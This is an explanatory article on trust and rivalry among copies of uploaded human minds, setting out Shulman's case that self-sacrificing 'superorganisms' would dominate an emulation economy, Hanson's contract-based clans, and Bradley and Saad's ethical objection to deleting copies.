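# Copy-clades: trust and rivalry among copies of uploaded minds

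## What copying a mind would mean, and why it matters for trust

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or "em", is a software model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. The idea interests economists and philosophers largely because software is easy to duplicate. If a person could run as a program, each extra copy would cost little more than the computer it ran on. All the copies would start with the same memories, skills and aims. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the copies would trust one another more than they trust strangers, and about what kind of society would follow if they did.

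"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters a lot for trust, because someone dealing with a copy of herself wants to know what it will do in a situation that no diary covers.

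People could build an emulation without understanding how thought works. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language. In his account, researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state in response to their neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer, with at least crude eyes and fingers attached to keep it from going mad. The emulation would act as if it had feelings, though whether it would actually feel anything is a separate dispute. The first emulations would therefore have the original person's whole personality, including any grudges, and probably nobody would know how to remove them.

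### How far the science has got

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. No one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Computing power is less of an obstacle. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners have run a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reported,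 but they built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than by copying an individual mouse's brain.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, and the virtual fly found food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Viral posts called this an upload, but the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a rebuttal from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, points out that the brain model only switches on walking and grooming routines built into the body model. It adds that a model without an individual's own memories is generic. Copies that cannot learn cannot drift apart, and without a personal past they have no loyalties to share,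 so the fly offers no evidence on how emulations would treat each other.

Forecasts have still shortened. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a full map of a mouse brain might now take about five years and $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and several billion dollars. He thinks the first human brain emulation is likely within a few decades. A Stanford project plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data collected over five years, but its feasibility and use remain open questions, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

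### Saving, forking, speeding up and deleting

If minds can be uploaded, Hanson expects the emulations to have extra wiring that lets someone cheaply read out the brain's whole state and write it in elsewhere. Nearly everything strange about emulations follows from this ability to copy them.

Reading the state out gives a saved state, a stored snapshot from which anyone with the hardware can start fresh copies. It works as a backup, and also as a mould. An emulation that saves itself on a good morning, rested and with the case files fresh in mind, can send that morning's self to work as often as it likes. Writing the state into a second machine while the first keeps running is a fork: one mind becomes two, and each continues separately. (The word also serves for either of the two.)

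Emulations could also run at different speeds. In one example, Hanson uses a speed of about 260 times the human rate, at which a subjective year lasts less than a day and a half. If two forks parted on a Monday and one ran at that speed while the other ran at human speed, they would differ by about five years of experience when they met the following Monday.

Deletion stops a copy and erases it. If a saved state exists, everything since the last save is lost. Some people would call this death. Others, Hanson suggests, would think it not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Which of them is right, or at least which attitude copies would take, depends partly on theories of personal identity. A reset deletes a running copy and replaces it with a fresh copy of a saved state. The new copy has the loyalties of the saved state and knows nothing the old copy learned after that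 state was saved.

### What two copies share, and for how long

The two minds are identical at the instant of the fork. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that they share motives, loyalties and dispositions as well as memories and skills. Each copy also knows the other's secrets and how she behaves when she lies, which is better information than any spouse or business partner has had about anyone.

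The information begins to go out of date immediately. Each copy has experiences that the other lacks, makes promises the other has not heard about, and works for people the other may never meet. The main concern in the literature is value drift, the change in a copy's aims and loyalties as its experiences diverge from those of the other copies. Nobody knows how fast this would happen.

An original and her copy never share some things. Hanson imagines a lawyer who agrees to be copied on the understanding that the original keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts from scratch. In the first second they agree about everything, so both want the painting. Each can predict very well what the other will do, but has much less assurance that the other will do it for her benefit. Trust ordinarily requires both predictability and goodwill, and most of the disagreement about copies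 concerns goodwill.

The prediction alone could still be very useful, because strangers might be harder to trust than they are now. Hanson notes that an emulation may have direct control over its face, so it might not show the small involuntary signs that give liars away. Torture would leave no physical trace on a mind. A pirate who stole a single copy could run millions of copies of it as slaves in hidden places, and Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security as a result. Under those conditions, a colleague whose character one already knows from the inside would be clearly appealing.

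### Copy-clades, clans and superorganisms

Repeated forking produces a family tree. Suppose someone scans Ann, saves the result, and starts two copies, B and C, from that saved state. A year later C forks, creating D. B and C are copy-siblings because both come from the same earlier mind, and D is C's copy-descendant. Together they form Ann's copy-clade, which is all the copies that descend from one scanned person. A smaller clade can descend from one later version of that person, as C and D do. D is closer to C than to B because D and C share one more year of history. Biologists use "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants, but "copy-clade" is not a standard term in writing about emulations.

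The terms authors use for groups of copies tend to imply a theory of how the copies relate to each other. Hanson's "clan" is the set of copies of one original human, living under contracts and property rights. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. "Copy-clade" refers only to shared descent, so it applies whether the members are devoted to each other, do business together or sue each other.

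The debate goes back to Hanson's 1994 essay, which was mostly about wages and selection but allowed for both loyal families of copies and families that "might fight constantly". Bostrom made the selection argument more pessimistic in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he suggested that unrestrained competition among emulations might eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how abruptly machine intelligence might transform the world, and Carl Shulman contributed a post on emulation. Shulman's seven-page paper of 2010, which he described as a very brief sketch, was the first of these works to focus on relations between copies. Bostrom returned to emulations in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described a whole society of clans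 in detail.

### Why wages would fall, and who would go under

Nearly all of these authors assume a labour market in which most emulations are poor. Suppose a skilled emulation earns $10 an hour, and the hardware and energy to run it cost $1. Each extra copy then makes a profit of $9 an hour for whoever paid to start it, so people keep starting more. The new copies compete for the same work and push the wage down until it is close to $1, when copying is no longer profitable. That $1 floor is the subsistence wage, which just covers what an emulation needs to keep running.

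Even if most sensible people refused to be copied into poverty, it would hardly help. Hanson's lawyer considers taking a loan to pay for a copy, and accepts if she thinks the copy could repay it and still find life worth living. If even a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their work.

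If a new version does 10 percent more work per hour and an ordinary hour's output still sells for 1 dollar, the new version earns 1.10 dollars an hour and can bid up to that much for hardware. The older copies earn only 1 dollar and cannot match it. If manufacturers instead keep adding machines at the old rent of 1 dollar an hour, copies of the new version multiply until an ordinary hour's output sells for 1/1.1 dollars, or about 91 cents, which leaves the older copies 9 cents short every hour. In both cases the older copies face eviction, meaning that someone stops an emulation that can no longer pay for its hardware.

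At the original wage, the same difference in productivity would have meant earning 11 dollars rather than 10, and everyone could have paid the rent. Near subsistence, a small margin determines who can afford to exist, which is why Shulman can argue that even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the rest. A group of copies might gain its 10 percent advantage without being more talented, if it could safely do without some of the supervision, contracts, locks and lawsuits that others pay for.

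The one-dollar figure for hardware is a guess about a distant future. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 billion billion operations a second, roughly 25 times the speed that SciTechDaily gives for the Fugaku supercomputer. A higher hardware rent would raise the minimum price of labour without changing the argument. But the argument does require that copying be cheap and open to anyone who can raise the money, and that sellers compete. Hanson expects that some families would centrally control how many copies they have, as software firms control licences, to recover the cost of training. Where they succeed, the price of their labour stays well above the price of hardware.

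The process also requires that governments not block it. Shulman grants that regulation could do so inside one country, but argues that a country that restricted the process would soon be powerless against one that did not, in an economy that might double every few weeks. This argument is only as good as the growth estimate, which comes from the same family of economic models. Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them. He argues that total wealth should rise while wages fall, so people who own shares or land could gain, and a tax could compensate those who own neither.

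As its title indicates, his essay also assumes that uploads come first, before anyone can write software as capable as a person. In a talk on his later book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically put twenty years of progress at 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level abilities, which implied another two to four centuries. That forecast has held up poorly. If ordinary AI already does the contract lawyer's work for less than a dollar an hour, there is no 10-dollar wage to pay for the first copies, and emulations would start at the wage floor or find no paid work at all. The wage argument therefore depends on uploads arriving before such AI, while the question of trust arises as soon as two copies of anyone are running, however they are supported.

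## Shulman's case that self-sacrificing copies would win

When wages are just above the price of hardware, a lineage with even a modest advantage can drive its competitors out of the market. Shulman argued in his 2010 paper that the way copies treat one another could provide that advantage. Groups whose members accept deletion, he argued, would get far more work out of the same machines than groups whose members resist it, so they would come to fill an unregulated market.

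These groups are the superorganisms of Shulman's title. He defines them by their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves, for whatever reason. One member may accept deletion because she thinks the other copies are her, another out of patriotism, and a third on utilitarian grounds. Shulman thinks some people alive today already hold combinations of beliefs and values that would lead them to act this way. The members don't have to like each other, but each must be willing to stop running whenever the shared aim requires it.

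In a seminar talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he made the same case for software minds in general and compared the groups to social insects and to the cells of a body. The paper takes from biology the idea that selection favours cooperation more strongly when its benefits are greater, so most of the argument is about how large the benefits of self-sacrifice would be.

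### Working from the best hour of the day

People work unevenly because they tire, get bored with repetition, get distracted, and sleep for about a third of the day. An emulation would have the same weaknesses, but it could save its state at regular intervals and find out later which saved state produced the best work. For each short task, the group would start a new copy from that state and delete it when the task was done, freeing the hardware for the next copy.

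As an invented example, suppose an ordinary emulation works 8 hours a day at an average of 70 percent of its best rate. It does the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work a day but occupies its machine for all 24 hours, because its sleep and evenings need computing too. A succession of fresh copies on the same machine does 24 hours of peak work, a little over four times as much. If the machine rents for 1 dollar an hour, the ordinary emulation has to charge about 4.30 dollars per hour of peak work to cover the rent, while the copies can charge 1 dollar.

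Most of this factor comes from working 24 hours a day instead of 8, which is a factor of three. Choosing the best moment adds only a factor of about 1.4. The gain therefore shrinks if ordinary emulations work longer days. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects them to work perhaps 12 hours, which reduces the factor to 2.9. He estimates that short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", cut costs by a factor of two or three. Shulman says "severalfold" and gives no calculation. The research he cites is on human fatigue, including a study of doctors' long shifts and one of rest breaks at computer work. It can support the claim that output varies, but it doesn't establish by how much. Shulman and Hanson still roughly agree on the size of the raw gain, but they disagree about what is needed to achieve it.

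A copy started from last Tuesday's saved state knows nothing about today's task, and the time it takes to catch up can greatly reduce the advantage. If it spends a quarter of each hour reading its instructions, the machine yields 18 peak-hours a day and the advantage falls to 3.2. If it spends three quarters of each hour reading, the machine yields 6 peak-hours and the advantage nearly disappears. Shulman's remedy is to take a new snapshot once a copy has absorbed the background, and to start further copies from there. If twenty copies can use the same 45-minute briefing, it averages only about two minutes per copy. This works for a large job that divides into many pieces, but much less well for a stream of small, unrelated jobs.

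The other drawback is that deleting a copy erases what it has learned. It can leave notes for its successor, but notes are a poor substitute for judgement built up over ten years with the same client. The method suits work in which doing one task does not make you much better at the next. Hanson grants that short-lived copies give up chances to learn, but he still expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often on tasks that take about an hour.

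### Trials on thousands of copies

Shulman thinks a second use of copying might matter more than running emulations from a peak state, which multiplies output only once. A group could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest to free the machines. The gains would accumulate over repeated rounds. If each round raised output by 2 percent (another invented figure), seventy rounds would multiply it by four, and further rounds could raise it more.

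Differences between pupils have always made educational research on humans difficult. Copies of an upload would start out identical, including their memories, so a difference between groups taught in different ways would come from the teaching or from chance, and using enough copies would make the effect of chance small. Hanson noted the value of identical starting points in 1994, when he wrote that investors might combine them with the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or even torture, to change what uploads valued. He did not recommend this, but he expected someone to do it if it worked.

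Shulman extends the trials to the emulation software itself, which experimenters could alter to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Experimenters could search for those few only if they were able to discard the failures.

Some of the discoveries would work on anyone, and other lineages could copy or buy them. Others would depend on quirks of the particular mind in the trials, so rivals would gain nothing by stealing them. The larger the share of useful discoveries that depend on such quirks, the longer a leading group would keep its lead. Nobody knows what that share would be, but most ordinary teaching methods would probably work on other minds, while many direct changes to one person's neural wiring probably would not.

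### Known motives and limited numbers

The group can use the same methods to test character. Copies start with the loyalties of their saved state, so the group can examine one saved state exhaustively and then start as many copies as it wants. It can use psychological tests, staged temptations and direct observation of the software as it runs. A thousand hours of vetting, spread over a million copies, comes to less than four seconds per copy. The results become less reliable as the copies gather experience, but Shulman argues that members would consent to deletion before they had changed much.

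Staged tests might also improve behaviour outside the tests. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from real life, and thinks an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and behave well. Shulman later acknowledged a corresponding weakness of a uniform workforce. He and Bostrom point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an attacker could experiment on exact copies until he found a psychological vulnerability, then use it against every copy at once.

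Shared loyalty could also protect the profits needed to recover the cost of experiments. In the earlier example, one version of an emulation does 10 percent more work than its rivals. While its numbers stay limited, each copy clears 10 cents an hour after rent, so a million copies bring in 100,000 dollars an hour for further research. If the copies multiply freely, the falling wage wipes out that margin and leaves nothing for research. But every copy carries the improvement and could profit by starting a few copies on the side.

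Software companies deal with this by going to court. Shulman doubts that patents and copyrights would work as well for emulations. Punishing a person for reproducing without a licence raises ethical problems, and labour would be a much bigger share of business costs than software is now, so piracy would be more profitable than ever. Members of a superorganism would not pirate copies, because they want the group to have the money. He expects the same loyalty to help where no law applies, such as in political action.

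The restraint binds only members, not an outsider who steals a copy. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a state whose wealth lay mostly in the skills of its digital minds could lose that wealth through a single theft. They also suggest that the law might have to limit the right of individual AI instances to sell the intellectual property they embody, or nobody would invest in training them. Shulman hoped in the 2010 paper that loyalty would solve this problem, so the legal limit is presumably necessary only where loyalty is missing.

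### Where willing members would come from

Shulman also has to explain how groups of self-sacrificing copies could get started. One possibility is that their members hold a broad view of survival. Many people who have thought about the matter agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters and strict identity does not. Someone with that outlook might regard a reset as no worse than forgetting a party, to use Hanson's comparison.

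Such views come with conditions, however. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving humans for possible revival, mentions the argument that if identity consists mainly in memories, then creating and deleting branches of a person may be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist. A copy that works for an hour and is then deleted fails that condition unless someone finds a way to merge the hour's memories back, because the saved state contains only the older ones. People who share the theory could easily disagree about whether losing an hour matters.

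Copies devoted to a cause might sacrifice themselves whatever their theory of identity. In Shulman's example, a soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies remain to take up her projects and commitments. Those copies make the sacrifice easier for her than for an ordinary soldier, whose children lose their mother. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could approve of replacing herself with a copy that will do more good.

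Recruiters could also select for the right attitude when choosing whom to scan. Since one person can supply any number of workers, the attitude can be very rare, but that person also has to be good at the job. If one person in a thousand had the right attitude and one in a hundred thousand the right ability, and the two were unrelated, about 80 of the world's 8 billion people would have both. If both traits were one in a million, there would probably be nobody. Shulman expects the best candidates to offer some mixture of productivity, values and views about identity, which implies that recruiters would have to trade one against another. In 1994, Hanson predicted that investors would speed up this selection by seeking capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan.

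A superorganism needs copies who still accept being disposable after the fork, and the original's consent beforehand doesn't guarantee that. In the comments under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one reader argued that it would be easy to find people who would consent to copying on almost any terms, since an egoist who does not identify with his copies has no reason to care what happens to them. Such an egoist may well consent, but he would be the wrong recruit, because his copies would inherit his egoism and the one due for deletion would care about his own survival.

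Finally, Shulman expects the same mass trials that raise productivity to strengthen whatever willingness copies already have to sacrifice themselves. Even someone who cared only about her own copy-descendants would want to train them to care about each other. But trials that discard their failures need either subjects who already accept deletion or an owner who does not ask for their consent. If the subjects must be willing, the process has to begin by selecting people who accept deletion, because training can only strengthen a willingness they already have.

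### From an advantage to a majority

In the earlier example of a machine that rents for 1 dollar an hour, a group that works from peak states covers its costs at 1 dollar per peak-hour, while its self-concerned competitors need 4.30 dollars. At any price in between, the group makes money and the competitors cannot pay their rent. They work less, sell what they own, borrow if they can, and eventually face eviction. Shulman concludes that superorganisms "of one sort or another" could easily come to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. This would be true whether there were one superorganism or ten thousand rival ones.

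This conclusion is in some tension with the point about restrained reproduction. A group that limits its numbers to keep wages high also keeps them high for the self-concerned workers it was supposed to displace. The two ideas are compatible if the group makes enough copies to supply the whole market at, say, 4.20 dollars an hour, which is just too little for the others to live on and leaves the group a profit of 3.20 dollars an hour. Once a second superorganism with the same abilities appears, competition pushes the price towards 1 dollar, and the profits that were to pay for further experiments disappear.

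Displacement would also vary by trade. Short-lived copies have little advantage in work that needs months of unbroken experience, and a self-concerned emulation in such work could raise her fees to cover the higher rent, as long as her clients had no good alternative. The size of the superorganisms' majority would then depend on how much of the economy's work divides into short tasks. If Hanson is right that short-lived copies would do most of the economy's work, the majority would be large.

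Shulman adds that a government that tried to stop all this might find enforcement difficult without emulated police officers, who might themselves have to be superorganisms to keep their values stable. It would also have to deal with less restrictive countries abroad. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One permits self-sacrificing labour and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other forbids it and doubles every eight. The permissive country's economy would be eight times as large after 24 weeks and about ninety times as large after a year. With doubling times of twenty and forty years, the eightfold gap would take 120 years to open, giving the restrictive country several generations to negotiate, catch up or change its policy.

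Shulman expects that if doubling times were weeks, some nations would drop their restrictions to avoid falling behind. He expects others to come under the influence of the less regulated power, perhaps by force, since a large enough lead might let it disarm everyone else. A population that can replace its dead from storage might also accept military risks that would horrify a self-concerned one. Hanson made a milder version of this argument in 1994. He thought that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploads until some country developed them. The delay would make the change more sudden, because the supporting technology would be more mature.

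Ordinary law works poorly against such groups even without a race between countries. Bostrom and Shulman note that legal punishment relies on the individual's fear of it, and that someone willing to die for a shared goal has little fear of prison. They suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. But such a group can also spread across several countries and so survive action by any one of them.

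Shulman allows one exception to his forecast. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level, could control selection pressures everywhere. Otherwise, he expects competition within and between countries to push in the same direction. The forecast thus depends on wages near subsistence, very fast growth, and the absence of any effective world authority. Even if all three conditions hold, the conclusion could fail if self-concerned copies could achieve the same gains in some easier way.

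### What requires a willing death

Shulman attributes the productivity gains to the freedom to copy and delete emulations without objections from the ones being deleted. But the gains depend on copying and deletion to different degrees, and some hardly involve deletion.

Training is the clearest example of a gain that requires nobody to die. A group can train one emulation and then start a million copies of her, each with the finished skill. Vetting one saved state and hiring only its copies requires no deaths either. Comparing teaching methods leaves many pupils who took an inferior course, but they are still competent, and many of them could take jobs. Limiting reproduction requires members to forgo private profit, which is a much more familiar sacrifice than dying. People make it whenever they honour a licence they could break.

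Running every task from a peak state requires each copy to leave the machine within the hour, but the copy need not be erased. Hanson estimates that an emulation's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed, and he describes slow retirement as very cheap. Suppose a machine retires one copy every hour at a thousandth of human speed. After a thousand hours, or about six weeks, the retirees need as much computing as the worker does, and the amount they need keeps rising. At a millionth of human speed, it would take 114 years to reach that point, but a retiree would also need 114 years to experience one hour, which seems little different from being paused. Alternatively, each copy's final state could be stored. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes, so they should be able to afford one file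 per copy.

A self-concerned copy, then, might have to choose between going into storage and fighting to stay on the machine. Storage is much less frightening than deletion if the copy has a real prospect of waking up. But each machine would add 8,760 stored copies a year to the queue, all with a claim on future hardware, in an economy where people can barely pay for the hardware they already use. A copy who knew this might reasonably think the promise of revival was empty.

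Even if copies have to be deleted, they may not need to be devoted to a superorganism. In his October 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued that an emulation could agree to the terms of a short life before the copy exists, under ordinary property and contract law, and that this would demand much less of human nature than such loyalty would. Hanson's emulations also see the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. By Shulman's broad definition, some of these emulations might already count as members of a superorganism if they accept deletion for a shared aim and not only because they agreed to it in a contract.

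Of the gains from self-sacrifice, those from risky experiments on the emulation software depend most heavily on copies' willingness to be deleted. Most of these experiments would produce damaged minds that could not take other jobs and for whom retirement might be cruel. A contract signed beforehand is also weakest here, because the copy that has to honour it may no longer be able to understand it. If such experiments were the main source of progress, groups that accept them without reservation would pull ahead, and Shulman's conclusion would be hard to avoid. If most progress came from better teaching and well-timed saves, self-concerned copies could keep up with somewhat more administrative work.

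### The objection to making minds that accept deletion

Shulman forecasts these practices but does not recommend them. Whether they would be wrong is a separate question, and a pressing one because so many copies could be deleted. A million machines that each ran one-hour copies around the clock would delete 8.76 billion copies a year, more than the number of people now alive.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, work through the moral case with an imaginary emulation called Emma. They are mainly concerned with how developers try to give AI systems safe goals, but Emma's working life comes partly from Shulman, whom they cite. The company that owns her finds letting her sleep or decline expensive, so it keeps rolling her back to earlier, more productive states. For many office tasks, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting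 work after a nice vacation. For research, she splits a problem into parts and assigns them to copies that exist only long enough to solve them and report back.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongfully destroys people. Some people might survive having their memories erased, but the company routinely deletes entire copies of Emma, leaving nothing of the person each had become. Destroying a person usually wrongs them seriously unless there is a special excuse, such as self-defence, and the company cannot claim self-defence against someone who poses no immediate threat. Bradley and Saad add that, on some standard accounts, death is bad because of what it takes away, so deletion could be worse for an emulation than death is for a human, because she might otherwise have lived indefinitely.

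An owner might answer that the copy would never have existed without the arrangement, and that an hour of pleasant, absorbing work is better than nothing. Bradley and Saad consider the general reply that the good in a life offsets the harm done to it. They doubt that owners would pay for the good part, since most people don't pay extra for meat from well-treated animals. They also deny that benefits cancel wrongs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. And a benefit to one copy cannot make up for a wrong to another. This last point counts against treating the whole copy-clade as a single beneficiary, but only if the copies are separate people, which a member of a superorganism with a broad view of survival would deny.

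In their view, backups do not solve the problem. Saving Emma more often reduces the destruction, but it also creates more Emmas to whom the company owes something. Somebody still has to decide when to save her and who will look after the saved states permanently.

The reply closest to Shulman's picture is that the copies do not mind being deleted. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza. Its makers have given it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and send back data, and it goes joyfully. If that is permissible, deleting a willing copy might be too. Bradley and Saad answer that its permissibility is far from clear. A being that throws itself away for something trivial lacks self-respect, and its makers wrong it by building it that way. They may also owe it a chance to reflect on its values and change them.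 A further problem in Emma's case is that her owners could not install the values at the beginning. They had to train her into them, and she could not have consented in advance to the training that produced her consent.

How far this objection applies to a superorganism depends on where its members came from. It applies in full to training and to experiments on unwilling subjects, but it is weaker against selection. If someone held her views about survival for decades before she was scanned, understood exactly what short-lived copies do, and volunteered, then nobody manufactured her consent, and her copies remember giving it. The worry about triviality remains, because most of the tasks copies would die for are closer to reconciling invoices than to defending their country.

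In later work, Shulman and Bostrom hold that designing a mind to have particular motives is not generally wrong, and that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. But they do not regard consent as a reliable safeguard, even for a mind as capable as a human adult. One problem is that consent can be engineered. Another is that an unusually compliant individual might copy itself to meet market demand for compliance, until its copies form an enormous exploited underclass. Each copy may agree sincerely, but the copies have been selected for their willingness to agree.

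The objection still applies if we are unsure whether emulations feel anything. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least even odds that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They argue that even a 1 percent chance would be too high to ignore, given the number of copies and their total running time.

The remaining excuse is that if one company or country treats its emulations decently, a less scrupulous competitor will win. Shulman's argument about rival jurisdictions implies that people will say this, and that they may be right. Bradley and Saad call the excuse perversely self-fulfilling, because the race exists only while enough competitors believe in it, and they hold that the leader has a special duty not to start it. They admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult. A leader who held back would be relying on the others to do the same, and with economies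 doubling in weeks, it would have little time to find out whether they had.

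## Hanson's case for clans held together by contract

Hanson accepts much of Shulman's economics, but he thinks a society of copies could run on familiar institutions such as loans, insurance and employment contracts, even if the copies were only moderately loyal to one another. In 2008 he doubted that copies would be loyal to one another at all, but by the time of *The Age of Em* he expected emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins.

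### What a clan does

Hanson expects about a thousand clans, each descended from one human, to earn most of the wages. Each would be familiar enough to go by a single name, such as John. An employer who had hired forty Johns would have a fair idea of what the forty-first would be like. The common clans would know each other well and discriminate against rare ones.

One dishonest John lowers the price of every other John, so the clan has a reason to police its members. Hanson's clans are also legally liable for what their members do, and he thinks this pressure would make emulations fairly trustworthy. He had already suggested in a footnote to his 1994 essay that courts could hold all copies responsible for the acts of any one of them. If the punishment was a fine, the copies could insure against each other's misdeeds. Lenders could make loans to a whole family of copies, or refuse credit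 to anyone whose copy-sibling had defaulted on purpose.

Suppose a clan has a million members, and each year one in ten thousand of them does 5,000 dollars' worth of damage. The damage totals 500,000 dollars a year, or 50 cents per member, which even a very poor worker could pay. But this assumes that the hundred members cause damage for separate reasons. If a swindler exploits a weakness that all the members share, the claims may all arrive in the same week.

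A commenter on Overcoming Bias described a similar problem with mergers. If you own shares in two companies and one goes bankrupt, you still have the other, but in a merged company the failing half can keep using up the healthy half's money. Joint liability merges copies in much the same way. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that this was a disadvantage of size for firms but doubted that it was the main one.

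Clans also negotiate wages, buy goods and act together in politics. Hanson expects competition to favour personalities that are good at governing people exactly like themselves. Some clans might bind themselves to decision markets, where traders bet on how each proposed policy would affect the clan's profits or long-term influence.

These arrangements don't require much affection between copies. Another commenter predicted that copies would identify with each other far more strongly than people do now. In the same reply, Hanson allowed for more altruism, "but maybe not 'far more' in the median clan". He also assumes that copies cannot share memories formed after they split, which makes a clan more like a family than one person in many places.

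In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson said he had struggled to work out how emulations would feel about their own copies, because no existing relationship is much like it. He saw a risk that copies would feel competitive, and expected clans to work hard to prevent this. A clan might stop its members from observing one another, so that a member would know the clan only as a voice in her ear giving advice. He compared this to living in a house that looks exactly like twenty others, which is easier to accept if the others are on different streets. The trust he predicts is therefore largely trust in the clan as an institution, and it may depend on members rarely meeting.

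### Teammates from other clans

An emulation's closest companions would probably come from other clans. According to the summary of the book in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, clans would specialise in certain kinds of work. Employers would build teams from clans that worked well together, then copy each successful team as many times as they needed.

Copying a whole team preserves its friendships. If a firm copies only John, the new John remembers colleagues who already work with another John, but if it copies the whole team, he wakes up among people who remember working with him. Hanson expects such teams to start together, retire or end together, almost never break up, and mostly socialise among themselves. This applies to work that employs many identical teams. In niche work, associates would coordinate less about when to start and retire.

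Hanson distinguishes trust in the clan from trust in the team, though he does not say outright that emulations would trust teammates more than members of their own clan. The clan provides credit, legal cover and advice based on the lives of millions of similar copies. Because emulations feel secure in their clan, Hanson expects most of them to put their personal energy into identifying with their job, team and associates. He also thinks they might let teammates read the surface of their minds, while using software to hide their feelings from outsiders. Newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. A copy of John might therefore borrow money through his clan but confide in his teammate Mary sooner than in the John on another copy of the team.

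Spurs, Hanson's short-lived copies, could also help members of different clans trust each other. Suppose John wants to convince Mary that a deal is sound, but his reasons are secret. Each puts a spur into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe. John's spur explains everything to Mary's spur, the safe sends out a single yes or no, and both spurs end. Mary learns whether the secret would have convinced her without learning it or having to trust John, though she must trust her own copy for an hour.

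### Why shared values are not enough

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson attributes to Shulman the intuition that a mind's values are like a small file, which a group could install in every member with very little effort. He doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. More basically, he objects that members with identical values can still coordinate poorly.

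Two copies of a repairer can fail to coordinate even if both want only to save their clan as much money as possible. Suppose two machines break down at once, one worth 60 dollars to fix and the other 50, and the copies can't talk. Each sees that the 60-dollar machine matters more and goes there, so the clan saves 60 dollars instead of 110. Their similarity makes them more likely to choose the same machine. If each tosses a coin instead, the clan saves 82.50 dollars on average. A dispatcher, or a rule that makes each repairer responsible for one machine, would save the full 110 dollars, even if the repairers disliked each other.

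Shared aims do help with a different problem, that of workers shirking or stealing. One reader of Hanson's post objected that even there, the content of the values matters rather than the sharing. The reader argued that emulations must rank the group's needs, as some chain of command expresses them, above their own lives. If they all believe instead that the individual is paramount, they share a value but will still make a hopeless superorganism.

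Hanson would deal with shirking and theft through property, contract and trade. Farmers, he points out, long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and often lost out to others who used resources more efficiently. This system rewarded efficient use of land without requiring farmers to be devoted to one another. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and records exist, he argues, applying them inside a clan should take little effort compared with creating and maintaining strongly shared values.

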